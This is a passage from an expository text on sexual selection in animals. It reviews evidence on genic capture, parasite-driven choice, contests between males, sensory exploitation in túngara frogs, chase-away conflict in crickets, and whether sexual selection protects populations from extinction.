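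Breeding experiments also confirm that some fathers have healthier young. *Good Genes and Sexual Selection in Dung Beetles* (Garcia-Gonzalez and Simmons, 2011) found that in *Onthophagus taurus*, the father's identity affected how many eggs developed into adults and how well his sons, but not his daughters, survived to maturity. A choosy female would need this genetic variation, but the finding doesn't show that she can detect it.

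Dugand, Tomkins and Kennington (2019), in *Molecular evidence supports a genic capture resolution of the lek paradox*, looked for the mutations themselves. For 14 generations, they bred four lines of fruit flies from males that had won a mating trial and four from males that had failed. If losers carry more harmful mutations, their lines should become more genetically diverse than the winners' lines, because harmful versions of a gene are usually rare and diversity is greatest when two versions are equally common. For example, a harmful version with a starting frequency of 8 per cent gives a diversity of 0.15 on a standard measure. Breeding from winners might reduce the frequency to 2 per cent and diversity to 0.04, while breeding from losers might raise them to 30 per cent and 0.42.

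The flies fitted this prediction. Dugand and colleagues found 68 variants whose frequencies clearly separated the two kinds of line, and 65 of them were less diverse in the lines bred from winners. The rarer version of these variants had a median starting frequency of about 8 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for variants picked at random. No biological function stood out among the 68, as expected if mating success depends on general condition, though 68 variants are few for such a test. Simulations suggested that chance alone was unlikely to have reduced diversity in the winners' lines. The experiment is strong evidence that male mating success depends on rare harmful mutations. It selected flies for mating success rather than for an ornament, so it does not show what the females were judging.

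### Harmful mutations in black grouse

In *Predicted deleterious mutations reveal the genetic architecture of male reproductive success*, Chen, Soulsbury and colleagues (2025) sequenced the genomes of 190 wild male black grouse from five leks in central Finland, where observers had counted copulations from 2002 to 2012. To estimate each male's mutation load, the burden of harmful mutations he carries, they looked for mutations at places in the genome that have hardly changed during bird evolution, because a mutation there is probably harmful. The average male carried about 121,000 such mutations.

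Males with a higher load of harmful mutations mated less over their lives. The standardised effect was −0.21, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −0.27 to −0.14, and the load explained about 2 per cent of the variation in lifetime mating success. Inbreeding explained 0.8 per cent. The link with load is fairly clear but weak, and most of the variation in mating success has other causes. The true effect of harmful mutations may be larger, because counting them by their position in the genome measures their harm only crudely.

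Some results are less clear. A second method, which predicts damage to proteins, gave an effect of −0.11, but the interval included zero when Chen and colleagues kept variants that the software had flagged as doubtful. In the protein-coding parts of genes, males with more mutations at the unchanging sites even mated more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the worst of these mutations kill chicks, so the ones found in adults are less harmful.

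The study also used yearly measurements of three ornaments (the lyre-shaped tail, the eye combs and the blue of the plumage) and three behaviours. It found that load affected mating success only through lek attendance, the time a male spent on the display ground. It found no such effect through the ornaments, the traits that most resemble the peacock's train. The attendance result fits genic capture, since a male needs resources to keep turning up. But attendance also helps males win central territories from their rivals, so female choice may not be the only reason it raises mating success.

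### Ornaments that do not fit

Even the first claim is truer of some ornaments than of others. Male collared flycatchers have a white patch on the forehead and another on the wing, and males with larger patches do better at finding mates both in Hungary and on the Swedish island of Gotland. An earlier experiment on Gotland changed the number of chicks that males had to feed. The extra work affected the size of their forehead patches the next year but not the size of their wing patches.

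Hegyi, Laczi and colleagues repeated the experiment in Hungary over five breeding seasons, adding or removing two chicks, and got the opposite result (*Experimental data suggest between population reversal in the condition dependence*, 2025). Fathers with enlarged broods grew smaller wing patches the next year, while their forehead patches did not change detectably. Sons from enlarged broods also had smaller wing patches as adults.

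The samples were small, with 48 fathers and 15 sons. The two experiments were three decades apart, and Hegyi and colleagues could not get the Swedish data for a direct comparison. An older Hungarian experiment, from about the same time as the Swedish one, also found no effect on the forehead patch, so a change over time is a less likely explanation. If the reversal is real, condition dependence is not a fixed property of an ornament. Each population would also have at least one patch that helps males find mates but does not seem to reflect this kind of hardship.

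Sand lizards raise a problem for the second claim. Males have a green badge on their sides that signals fighting ability. In *Quantitative genetics of breeding coloration in sand lizards*, Lindsay, Bererhi and colleagues (2023) used a pedigree of 138 males and nine years of measurements to estimate heritability. It was 0.33 for badge size but only 0.005 for body condition, measured as weight for a given length. Genic capture requires genetic variation in condition, so they thought it unlikely here. However, the standard error for body condition was 0.17, so its heritability could still be moderate. They add that genic capture may work differently for a badge used in contests between males than for an ornament that females use to choose mates.

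A third difficulty is that females judge several traits together. Each trait can vary genetically while the combination that females like best hardly varies at all, just as a population can contain many tall people and many slim people but few who are both. In a study of the fruit fly *Drosophila serrata*, *Multivariate Quantitative Genetics and the Lek Paradox*, Hine, Chenoweth and Blows (2004) concluded that sustained sexual selection may be enough to deplete genetic variance in the combination of traits that females prefer. The review *A Paradox of Genetic Variance in Epigamic Traits* adds that direct evidence that ornaments are unusually sensitive to mutation is still scarce. In a fruit-fly experiment reported in *Relative Effectiveness of Mating Success and Sperm Competition at Eliminating Deleterious Mutations*, males with any of several known harmful mutations mated less, but their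 sperm competed as well as other males' sperm.

### What counts as condition

Many of these results depend on how researchers measure condition. Field biologists can't measure an animal's resources directly, so they often use body mass corrected for size, as in the lizards. But a heavy animal may just carry more water or muscle, and a lean one may be healthy. *Body Morphology, Energy Stores, and Muscle Enzyme Activity*, a study of cricket song, reports that several researchers consider the measure inappropriate. It cites the biologist Geoffrey Hill, who defines condition much more broadly, as the capacity to keep essential cell processes working well.

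Whether a study supports genic capture can depend on how it measures condition. Lindsay and colleagues note that in singing mice, measures of body composition were more heritable than measures of how metabolism responds to fasting, and only body composition showed genetic links to song consistent with genic capture. Display can also affect condition. When researchers artificially enlarged the badges of sand lizards, the lizards' condition improved, probably because they got better access to food.

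Balfour and colleagues argue that the only useful way to judge a measure of condition is by whether it correlates with higher fitness. This is sensible, but it can make the theory hard to refute. If an ornament doesn't correlate with one measure of condition, a defender can say that the researchers should have used another. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to choose the measure in advance or avoid the problem by manipulating diet or inbreeding.

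Across many studies, males' ornaments are positively but weakly correlated with their condition or fitness. *Ornaments are equally informative in male and female birds* combined 981 estimates from species in which both sexes have ornaments. The average correlation for males was about 0.22, so ornaments explained roughly 5 per cent of the variation in condition or fitness. A female who chose by one ornament alone would often pick the worse of two males.

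### Parasites, places and rare patterns

William Hamilton and Marlene Zuk offered a different solution in 1982. Suppose most animals carry a gene that protects them against the most common strain of a parasite. A strain that can overcome this gene then spreads, and a different resistance gene becomes more useful. By the time that gene is common, the parasites have changed again. Because the best genes keep changing, selection never eliminates the genetic differences between males. If sick males cannot keep their plumage bright or display vigorously, females that choose showy males get whichever resistance genes currently work.

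If this is right, males with better ornaments should have fewer parasites than other males of their species. *Ornaments indicate parasite load only if they are dynamic* (Dougherty, Rovenolt and colleagues, 2023) combined 424 correlations from 142 studies and found only a weak relationship in that direction. The relationship was stronger for ornaments that can change quickly, such as behaviour and skin colour, and for parasites that can pass between partners during sex.

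The second pattern suggests a simpler benefit. A female who avoids an infected male is less likely to catch his parasites, which benefits her even if all males have identical genes. For such species there is no lek paradox to solve, because the female gains more than sperm. The correlations are consistent with Hamilton and Zuk's cycles but cannot confirm them, since a male may have few parasites because he was never exposed to any. An early test, *Satin bowerbird parasites* (Borgia 1986), did not find that females preferred males with fewer parasites. Nearly all matings went to males that held bowers, the stick structures where they court, and most of those males were uninfected anyway.

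Pomiankowski and Møller attributed the variation they found in ornaments to selection. If each extra centimetre of tail wins more matings than the one before, selection favours genes that make tails more variable, because the longest-tailed males gain more than the shortest-tailed lose. Rowe and Houle object that this explanation is based only on matings. Male field crickets that call for longer, for example, attract more females, but also more of the parasitic flies that find crickets by their song. Once such harm balances the gains, males in any given condition do best with an intermediate ornament, and selection reduces variation.

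Different environments can also preserve genetic differences. A gene version that helps males in a wet valley may harm them on a dry hillside, so neither version takes over while animals move between the valley and the hillside. Kokko and Heubel discuss this alongside genic capture in *Condition-dependence, genotype-by-environment interactions and the lek paradox*, and the two processes can work together. But the same movement makes ornaments less reliable, because a male that grew a fine tail in the valley may father young that do poorly on the hillside.

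Male guppies with uncommon colour patterns have an advantage because females seem to find rarity attractive, but they lose it as their pattern becomes common. *Ancient inversion polymorphisms associate with sexually selected traits across natural guppy populations* links these patterns to inversions, which are flipped stretches of chromosome that tend to be inherited as a block. Selection for rare patterns could keep several versions of a block in a population for a very long time. This would explain why male guppies remain so varied, even if they did not differ in health. A female that chose a rare male would then benefit mainly by having sons with an uncommon pattern, and only while that pattern stayed uncommon.

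## Rivalry, sensory exploitation and resistance by choosers

A display can become exaggerated even if it gives females no information and no genetic link with their preference drives it. Males may need larger weapons or signals because their rivals have them. A display may trigger a response that females evolved for finding food or avoiding danger. Or females may become harder to persuade, so males must display more to get the same result.

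### Contests in which only relative size counts

Suppose two males fight over a prize that adds 4 units of fitness, such as access to a group of females. The male with larger weapons wins, and equally armed males each get half the prize on average. Growing large weapons lowers a male's fitness by 1 unit, while growing small ones has no effect on it. The table shows the first male's net gain in fitness.

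| First male's weapons | Rival has small weapons | Rival has large weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 0 |
| Large | 3 | 1 |

A male does better with large weapons whatever his rival has, so both males grow them. Each then gets 1 unit, instead of the 2 he would have had if both had kept their weapons small, because both bear the burden of large weapons and neither gains an advantage over the other.

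If weapons can keep growing in steps that each take 1 unit, the same thing happens again. Two males with weapons of size 2 gain nothing, since half the prize only replaces the 2 units each has used. Either could grow his weapons to size 3, win the whole prize and be left with 1 unit. But a male whose rival has weapons of size 3 gains nothing by growing his own to size 4, so he does just as well with none. Escalation stops when the weapons use up the value of the prize, and by then some males do at least as well by not arming. In the dung beetle *Onthophagus taurus*, for example, small males grow hardly any horns and sneak past the large horned males that guard the females' tunnels.

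Rivals can escalate further when the prize is larger. According to Waggoner's lecture slides, *Behavioral Evolution and Sexual Selection*, fewer than a third of male northern elephant seals mate, and the top five may get half of the matings. Their fights are often lethal. When less is at stake, selection often favours less harmful ritual contests, such as neck-wrestling in giraffes or bugling in elk. A male who retreats from a stronger rival's signal loses the prize but avoids injury.

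*Runaway evolution from male-male competition* (Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf, 2021) models how these signals can also escalate. In the model, a male's signal honestly indicates his aggression, and males respond to their rivals' signals. As signals evolve, so does the aggression each male faces, which can strengthen selection for still larger signals.

A simplified version in the terms of Lande's model shows the feedback. Let ā be the average aggression a male meets, and m the extra selection for larger signals that each unit of aggression creates. If natural selection opposes large signals as it did in Lande's model, the force on the signal is

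β = mā − (z̄ − θ)/ω².

Now suppose that average aggression rises by r whenever the average signal grows by one unit. The force then increases as the signal grows if

mr > 1/ω².

With ω² at 100, as for the invented birds, and r at 0.1, a runaway requires m to be greater than 0.1. If males bluff, larger signals do not come with more aggression, so r is zero and the signal cannot run away. Moore and colleagues see this need for honest signals to rivals as a key difference from runaway through mate choice, which works even if the ornament is arbitrary and females learn nothing from it.

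Like Lande's equations, this version has no upper limit. In real animals, the escalation would end when larger signals became too dangerous to carry, or when so many weak males could fake them that rivals stopped responding.

Genetic data could help distinguish this process from Fisher's, because this process requires genes for large signals to occur with genes for aggression, whereas Fisher's requires them to occur with genes for female preference. Field biologists can also ask whether females favour some males because they win fights. *Fighting isn't sexy in lekking greater sage-grouse* examined this in a North American bird whose males display and fight on leks. It compared two statistical models of when females solicited matings. A model based on aggression between males explained the observations much less well than one in which some males were more attractive than others. Including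 fights won and matings interrupted did not improve the better model. Fights therefore do not seem to explain which males these females choose, though a male may still gain from fighting by stopping his rivals from mating.

### Displays that exploit the senses

In sensory exploitation, a display succeeds because it triggers a response that the receiver's senses already had for other reasons. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* gives examples of ornaments that may have spread because they match what females already look for. Some male guppies have red spots, and female guppies look for red fruit to eat. In some fish of the subfamily Goodeinae, males have a yellow band at the end of the tail, and females hunt yellow worms. The response need not have had any use, since it can also be a side effect of how an animal's body works, as Frame and Servedio (2012)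 point out in *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias*.

The biologist Michael Ryan introduced the term "sensory exploitation" in 1990. He told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*, that the idea was related to Niko Tinbergen's supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural trigger that provokes a stronger response than the trigger itself. Many colleagues disliked the idea. Ryan recalled hearing that nobody at Cornell, where he had done his doctorate, saw any validity in it, and he thought some critics took it for an attack on adaptation.

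His evidence came from túngara frogs, which he studied in Panama. Males attract females with a whine, to which they can add one or more short "chucks". Females strongly prefer calls with chucks, especially low-pitched ones, which larger males produce. A frog's inner ear has one organ for low frequencies and another for high ones. The whine mainly stimulates the first, and the chuck was thought to make the call more attractive by stimulating the second.

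Ryan recorded the calls of 54 male túngara frogs. His colleague Walter Wilczynski measured the tuning of females' ears with electrodes, and James Fox simulated how strongly different chucks would stimulate them. The ear's high-frequency organ was most sensitive to pitches slightly below that of the average chuck, which would explain why females prefer low chucks. The ears of a related species, *coloradorum*, had much the same tuning, although its males never make chucks. Ryan and his colleagues concluded that the tuning was older than the chuck and so could not have evolved together with it. In 1993, Ryan and Stanley Rand reported that *coloradorum* females preferred their own males' calls with three túngara chucks added.

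### The frogs re-tested

Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, repeated the last of these tests with three species that do not make chucks. He placed each wild-caught female midway between two speakers, 80 centimetres from each. One speaker played a call of her own species, and the other played the same call with one chuck added. He counted a choice when she came within 10 centimetres of a speaker.

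| Species | Females choosing the call with a chuck | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *coloradorum* | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| *randi* | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| A species not yet named | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| Túngara frog (earlier study) | 3,135 of 3,662 | 86% |

None of the three species preferred the chuck, and *randi* females significantly preferred the call without it. Nearly all the females approached a call of their own species rather than white noise, so they were able to choose under these conditions.

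Ron suggests that Ryan and Rand got a different result because they added three chucks. One chuck raises the energy of a *coloradorum* call by 29 per cent, but three nearly double it, and frogs tend to prefer more energetic calls. He also combined the available data on eight populations and species, and found that females preferred chucks only in the two whose males make them. Preference and chuck therefore seemed to have arisen together on the frogs' family tree, as the Fisher process or choice for good genes would predict.

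This reconstruction is less secure than the experiments. Ron counted a preference as present only if it was statistically significant, so he scored one population as having none even though 15 of 22 females chose the chuck. When he assigned preferences to the untested species at random, he could no longer determine whether the common ancestor had preferred chucks.

The results also cast doubt on Ryan's claim of an ancient preference for the chuck itself, but Ron's table of ear measurements still fits Ryan's claim about pitch. The high-frequency organ of túngara frogs is most sensitive at about 2.1 kilohertz, close to the 2.2 of *coloradorum*, while the upper peak of the túngara call lies at about 2.5. Sensitive ears are not enough to make a sound attractive, though, so how the brain processes the sound must matter too. Calls without chucks contained as much high-frequency energy as calls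 with them, and the extra stimulation from a chuck put *randi* females off.

### Older preferences in fish, and in people

The best evidence for sensory exploitation is a preference in species that never had the ornament. In many African cichlids, males have egg-like spots on the anal fin. *A Sensory Bias Has Triggered the Evolution of Egg-Spots in Cichlid Fishes* reports a test of females of *Pseudocrenilabrus multicolor*, an early branch of this group whose males have no egg-spots. The females preferred an animated photograph of a male with an artificial spot to the same photograph without one, although the spot covered less than 1 per cent of his side. The species' position on the family tree suggests that this preference existed before the spots.

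Ryan also helped test whether people share animals' tastes. James, Woolley and colleagues (2026), in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, played 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species to 4,196 people online and asked which sound in each pair they liked more. Earlier experiments had shown which one the animals preferred. People agreed with the animals 56 per cent of the time when the animals' preference was at least two to one, and 60 per cent of the time when it was at least three to one. People shared the animals' liking for added trills, clicks and chucks, and the frogs' liking for lower-pitched calls.

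Shared features of hearing could explain this agreement, but the Fisher process cannot, because human preferences cannot have a genetic covariance with frog calls. However, 56 per cent is not far above chance, and people sometimes disagreed with the animals. For example, people preferred the songs of zebra finches raised without a tutor, while the finches preferred normal songs. The agreement also does not show whether the preference or the call came first in any particular species.

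### What limits sensory exploitation

A female who follows a sensory bias may lose very little. If she has to choose a male anyway, and a spot or chuck makes one easier to notice, she may even save time. She loses more if the bias leads her away from better mates, or makes her respond to a male when she should be feeding.

Females' senses can also limit the display. Ryan and his collaborators found that female túngara frogs compare numbers of chucks by their ratio (UT Austin, *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males*, 2011). Going from one chuck to two doubles the number, but going from five to six adds only 20 per cent, so each further chuck makes less difference to the female. Frog-eating bats, which hunt by these calls, also judge them by ratio, so the extra danger from each chuck shrinks too. This suggests that the females' perception limits the calls more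 than the bats do.

A sensory bias could start a Fisher process. Frame and Servedio asked whether indirect selection would then strengthen the bias. They modelled males whose colour made them conspicuous to both females and predators, and introduced a gene that made females respond more strongly to conspicuous males. In a single population, the gene's frequency rose by at most 0.0025 in 10,000 generations. Stronger preferences could evolve only when two populations in different habitats exchanged a limited number of migrants. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' later finding that indirect selection on preference strength is very weak.

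An old preference therefore helps explain how an ornament began, but not necessarily how it became so large. To distinguish sensory exploitation from the Fisher process, biologists need to know whether the preference evolved before the ornament. Under sensory exploitation, the preference should be older and should also occur in related species that lack the ornament. In the Fisher process, the two grow together. The order can be hard to recover if both appeared on the same branch of the family tree.

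Females can also evolve to distinguish the display from what it imitates. Male sea lampreys release a scent that lamprey larvae also release. Migrating females follow the larval odour up rivers to find good spawning streams, and males seem to have exploited this response. But the larvae also release a larger amount of a second substance, which males do not produce. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* reports that females ready to spawn avoid this mixture and approach only males, so a scent that began as a deception now reliably leads them to a mate. Migrating females, which still need the larval odour to find a stream, do not make this distinction.

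### Females that resist

Females come under stronger pressure to change their response to males when that response reduces the number of young they leave. Sexual conflict arises when the best outcome for a male is not the best for the female. Fricke (2010) describes this conflict using two thresholds. A new male trait spreads once its advantage passes the lower threshold, but females gain from accepting males with it only above the higher one. Between the two, males gain from having the trait while females gain from resisting it.

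Males and females often conflict over how often to mate, because males can gain from matings that females would do better without. In 1998, Brett Holland and William Rice argued that such conflicts could exaggerate displays, in a process they called chase-away selection. It starts with sensory exploitation, in which males acquire a display that induces females to mate too often or otherwise against their own interests. Females that respond less strongly leave more young, so resistance spreads. Males then need a larger display to overcome it, which selects for still more resistance.

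For example, suppose a female mates when the size of a male's display multiplied by her sensitivity reaches 10. If her sensitivity is 1, a display of 10 is enough. If females evolve a sensitivity of 0.5, males need a display of 20. Once male displays reach that size, females mate as readily as before, but males carry displays twice as large.

Unwanted matings can harm females, and so can resisting them. Rowe (2005) notes that if resistance is harmful, females' fitness may decline as the two sexes evolve, and the population's fitness with it. He adds that the idea was at first expressed only in words, and that Sergey Gavrilets and colleagues formulated it mathematically in 2001.

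Chase-away selection predicts that females whose population has had a display for many generations will be less attracted to it than females that have never encountered it, and that responding to it will lower a female's fitness. The Fisher process predicts that females in the population with the display will have become more attracted to it, and sensory exploitation alone predicts that their attraction will not have changed.

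### A test with crickets

Sakaluk, Avery and Weddle (2006), in *Cryptic Sexual Conflict in Gift-Giving Insects*, made such a comparison with two species of cricket. When a male decorated cricket mates, he attaches a small capsule of sperm to the female, wrapped in a large lump of jelly. She eats the jelly for about 40 minutes while the sperm enter her body, and then usually eats the capsule. A larger lump takes her longer to eat, so more sperm enter. Earlier feeding experiments had found no effect of eating the jelly on females' survival, egg size or lifetime reproduction.

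The researchers suspected that the jelly also contained substances that made females less willing to mate again. This would benefit the male by reducing competition for his sperm, but harm the female, because in several cricket species females that mate repeatedly have more or fitter young. If decorated crickets had evolved resistance to these substances, the jelly should have more effect on females of a species that had never eaten it. For this test the researchers chose house crickets, whose males give no gift.

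In the first experiment, 14 of 17 female house crickets that had received no jelly mated again the next day, compared with 7 of 16 that had eaten it. But the females that ate the jelly also kept the sperm capsule on longer, so something in the sperm fluid might have caused the delay in remating.

The second experiment ruled this out by giving every female of both species an hour with the capsule. The jelly still delayed mating in house crickets that had mated before, but not in those that had been virgins. It had no detectable effect on decorated crickets, whether or not they had mated before. In the third experiment, females could hide from males in a large tank with shelters. The table gives the median courtship time before they mated again.

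| Species | After eating the jelly | Without the jelly |
|---|---|---|
| House cricket | 70 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Decorated cricket | 3.8 minutes | 4.4 minutes |

Chase-away selection predicts this difference between the species, and it appeared in a second, more natural setting. But the comparison involves only two species, which may react differently for other reasons. House crickets in the control group got no food in place of the jelly, so the delay could be a response to an unfamiliar meal rather than to a particular substance. The experiments also did not show that the gift had grown in response to female resistance, which is how the theory explains exaggeration.

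Later work on decorated crickets supports the view that the nuptial gift serves males more than females. In *Sexually antagonistic coevolution of the male nuptial gift and female feeding behaviour*, Burns-Dunn, Mortys and colleagues (2024) describe the gift as providing little nutrition and hindering the female's choice of whose sperm to keep.

### Is resistance different from choice?

The most basic criticism is that a female who accepts only the largest displays might be resisting manipulation or choosing the best male, and she would behave the same way in either case. Sakaluk and colleagues report that Gil Rosenthal and Maria Servedio made this objection in 1999. That year, Thomas Getty also argued that chase-away selection is only a noisy version of honest signalling. William Eberhard later objected that comparisons of insect and spider anatomy did not show the expected arms race. Rice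 and Holland conceded that one test of female behaviour might not settle the matter, but thought that comparisons between related species could.

Another approach is to remove the conflict and see whether its effects disappear. If a male and a female mate only with each other for life, a male who harms his mate has fewer offspring himself. Rice and Holland kept lines of fruit flies in enforced monogamy for many generations and compared them with promiscuous lines. Males in the monogamous lines became less harmful to females, and females became less resistant to harm.

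Critics suggested that the procedure had accidentally favoured small flies, and that small males would do less harm anyway. Rice and Holland (2005), in *Experimentally Enforced Monogamy*, tested this and other alternative explanations against measurements and rejected them all. Wensing, Koppik and Fricke (2017), however, in *Precopulatory but not postcopulatory male reproductive traits diverge*, describe the results from several insect species as mixed and partly conflicting. In their own fruit flies, more than 50 generations under different mating systems changed male traits that matter before mating but not those that matter afterwards. Even a clear result would show only that males and females evolve in response to conflict, not that conflict produced a particular ornament.

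### How a chase can end

The escalation may end when a larger display reduces males' fitness more than the extra matings raise it, or when more resistance harms females more than the matings they avoid would. It may also end with females resisting successfully. Sakaluk and colleagues think this has largely happened in decorated crickets, whose males give a jelly that no longer delays females' next mating. Males might keep producing the substances in the jelly because some females remain susceptible, or because the substances make it more appetising.

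Females can also evolve to suffer less harm from mating without making it harder for males to mate. Male bed bugs pierce the female's body wall to mate, and an elastic protein there, called resilin, reduces the damage. *Reduction of female copulatory damage by resilin represents evidence for tolerance* describes this as tolerance rather than resistance. Males gain nothing by evolving stronger ways to overcome tolerance, so it does not drive escalation between the sexes.

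A third possibility, modelled in *Female Sexual Polymorphism and Fecundity Consequences of Male Mating Harassment*, is that females split into separate genetic clusters and males get stuck between them. A male trait that works better on one cluster works worse on the other, so males gain nothing by changing in either direction. This state is named after Buridan's ass, which starved between two equal piles of hay because it had no reason to prefer either.

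## Whether strong sexual selection makes extinction more likely

The Irish elk, a giant deer that died out about 10,000 years ago, grew antlers weighing up to 40 kilograms. According to a popular story, the antlers became so heavy that males could no longer hold up their heads. This is at least conceivable, because selection favours males that outbreed their rivals even if the population shrinks as a result.

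Sexual selection could endanger a population in several ways. Ornaments and weapons can shorten males' lives, and sexual conflict can reduce the number of young that females raise. If a few males father most of the young, the next generation contains many half-siblings, which leads to inbreeding. But sexual selection could also protect a population. If males with many harmful mutations seldom mate, as in genic capture, those mutations become rarer and the population becomes healthier.

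Biologists measure the effect of skewed mating by the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation equally fast. With N_m breeding males and N_f breeding females, it is roughly

N_e = 4N_mN_f / (N_m + N_f).

If 50 males and 50 females all breed, the effective population size is 100. If only five of the males breed, it falls to about 18, and the population loses genetic variation more than five times as fast.

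### Why male deaths may matter little

Kokko and Brooks (2003), in *Sexy to die for?*, argue that the popular story about the elk is almost impossible in a constant environment, provided that only males bear the cost of the antlers. Suppose a heavily armed male mates M times a year and lives L years, while a lightly armed one mates m times a year and lives l years. Selection favours heavier antlers only if

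ML > ml, or M/m > l/L.

If lightly armed males live ten times as long as heavily armed ones, selection favors heavy antlers only if heavily armed males mate more than ten times as often each year. But as heavily armed males die off, many females become available, and lightly armed males can easily find them. Selection therefore turns against heavy antlers before females start going unmated. The population could die out only if the few heavily armed survivors kept every female to themselves.

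Male deaths may even help a population, because males and females often eat the same food. Kokko and Brooks imagine deer on an island where grass grows at a fixed rate g. Each female bears r young of each sex per unit of time, males eat γ times as much as females, and males die v times as fast. The less grass there is, the faster all the deer die. The number of females then settles at

F = g / [(1 + γ/v) ln(1 + 1/r)],

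and the number of males at F/v. The table uses their example, in which g is 1,000, r is 0.2 and males eat 50 per cent more than females.

| Male death rate (female = 1) | Females | Males | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223 | 223 | 446 |
| 2 | 319 | 159 | 478 |
| 5 | 429 | 86 | 515 |

When males die younger, they leave more grass for females, and the whole population grows. But sexual selection can also make males larger and hungrier. If males ate no more than females and died no faster, the island would support 279 females. Sexual selection increases that number only if it raises males' death rate by a larger factor than their appetite.

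### Harm to females, and rare disasters

A population is in more danger when a sexually selected trait harms females. In another of Kokko and Brooks's models, a gene makes males five times as successful at mating but cuts the fecundity of female carriers by 70 per cent. The gene spreads until 59 per cent of animals have it. By then, a male carrier has so many rivals with the same gene that his advantage only balances the harm to females.

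At this point, the average female's fecundity is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.3, or about 59 per cent of normal. If a female without the gene has 1.75 daughters, the average female has 1.03, and the population grows slowly. If she has 1.65, the average is 0.97, and the population eventually dies out. The gene does not become rarer as the population shrinks, because it still helps males that carry it compete with their rivals.

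Competition between males can also lower a population's reproductive rate. Kokko and Brooks note that Holland and Rice's fruit flies had a higher net reproductive rate after 47 generations of enforced monogamy. Inbreeding may add to the risk of extinction. *Male-benefit sexually antagonistic genotypes show elevated vulnerability to inbreeding* reports that genotypes good for males and bad for females suffered more from inbreeding than genotypes with the opposite effects.

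Kokko and Brooks could not explain why sexual conflict does not drive more species extinct. They suggest that females may evolve defences quickly enough, or that such extinctions are common. Plants with separate sexes, which usually rely on wind for pollination, are a possible example of the second explanation. Species that relied on insects may have died out because, whenever insects became scarce, the few that remained visited the showier male flowers.

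Male deaths can also wipe out a population if the environment changes. Kokko and Brooks imagine a disaster that kills every male with large antlers but spares some with small ones. The population dies out only if all its males have large antlers when the disaster strikes. Suppose large antlers arise by mutation about once every 100 years and then take 500 years to spread to all males. If disasters come every 50 years on average, large antlers are nearly always eliminated before they have spread to all males, and the population lasts about three million years on average. If disasters come every 1,000 years on average, the population lasts only about 1,800 years.

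This result assumes that large antlers are deadly in a disaster. Males might instead grow smaller ones in hard years, since many ornaments and weapons depend on the male's physical condition. Females' preferences can also adapt too slowly. In a model by Tanaka, described in *Investigating Climate Change and Reproduction*, a sudden environmental change leaves males with ornaments unsuited to the new conditions, which do extra harm to the population until the preference catches up.

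### Flour beetles forced to inbreed

The best experimental evidence that sexual selection protects populations comes from flour beetles. In *Sexual selection protects against extinction* (2015), Lumley, Michalczyk and colleagues kept twelve lines for about seven years. In six lines, either 90 males competed for 10 females or 10 males had 90 females, for 54 generations. In the other six, each female had either five males or only one, for 45 generations. The researchers matched the effective population size within each comparison, at 36 in the first and 40 in the second.

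They then founded 216 families from these lines and mated brothers with sisters for up to 20 generations. Inbreeding exposes hidden harmful mutations, so families that carry more of them should die out sooner. The table shows how many generations the families lasted on average.

| Comparison | Strong sexual selection | Weak or no sexual selection |
|---|---|---|
| 90 males to 10 females, or the reverse | 9.2 | 6.5 |
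| Five males per female, or one | 8.5 | 6.2 |

Eight of the 108 families with a history of strong sexual selection were still breeding after the twentieth generation, while none of the 108 with a history of weak sexual selection produced young after the tenth. Even without inbreeding, pairs from the lines with five males per female had about 30 per cent more offspring than pairs from the monogamous lines. Genetic markers showed no difference in overall diversity, so the monogamous lines had not been more inbred from the start.

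Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Mating Patterns Influence Vulnerability to the Extinction Vortex*, tested flour beetles under other stresses. Poor food, heat and sudden drops in population size all lowered fitness and raised extinction risk to a similar degree. Beetles with a history of enforced monogamy again coped worse.

These experiments gave indirect evidence of the mutations, based on how the families fared. Pointer and colleagues looked for the mutations directly by sequencing 84 beetles from the six lines with one or five males per female, after 156 generations of breeding this way. For each beetle, they counted three kinds of genetic variant that change a protein and divided each count by the number of variants that change no protein.

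Genetic variants that probably do no harm were equally common under both regimes, but those that probably damage a protein were rarer in the lines with five males per female. The reduction was greatest for variants that cut a protein short, which are likely to do the most harm. Overall genetic diversity and the degree of inbreeding were the same, so sexual selection seems to have removed harmful variants in particular. The X chromosome was a partial exception, because variants that cut a protein short were slightly more common there in the lines with five males per female.

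Pointer and colleagues also reanalysed Lumley and colleagues' data on how long families from these six lines lasted. Mutation load predicted extinction better than mating regime did, and adding regime to a statistical model that already included load did not improve the model. This fits the idea that sexual selection protected the families by removing harmful mutations. But there were only six values of load, one for each line, and load differed between the regimes, so it is hard to separate the effects of load and regime with these data. The beetles they sequenced also lived about 100 generations after those in the extinction test.

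The main limitation is that each line had an effective size of at most 40. In a large population that mates at random, if 1 per cent of the copies of a gene are harmful, only one animal in 10,000 has two harmful copies, while about 200 have one, whose effect may be hidden. In a tiny population, relatives often mate and more animals have two harmful copies, so competition for mates can remove those copies. Pointer and colleagues therefore expect sexual selection to remove harmful mutations less efficiently in large, outbred populations.

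### Flies and mites

The evidence from fruit flies is less clear. In *Sexual selection, genomic evolution and population fitness in Drosophila pseudoobscura*, Leigh, Thorpe and colleagues (2025) sequenced flies from lines kept for about 200 generations with either one male per female (monogamous) or six. Both groups had almost the same average number of new protein-changing mutations. The estimated share of harmful variants fell on two chromosomes in the six-male lines, but on the X chromosome it fell more in the monogamous lines.

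The monogamous flies carried more transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome. This could be a sign of poorer condition, because such elements may multiply more easily in stressed animals. In earlier work on the same lines, however, the flies with six males per female developed more slowly and survived hunger and drought less well, and their males were better at preventing females from mating again. Any benefit from removing mutations may therefore have come with harm from competition and conflict.

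A large experiment on bulb mites found no benefit from stronger sexual selection. Chmielewski, Parrett and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evolution Under Biased Sex Ratios*, kept eight lines of 1,000 mites for 28 generations, with three males per female in half of the lines and three females per male in the other half. Females from both kinds of line laid similar numbers of eggs, and inbreeding reduced their egg-laying to a similar degree. Rare genetic variants, which are often harmful, disappeared equally fast in both.

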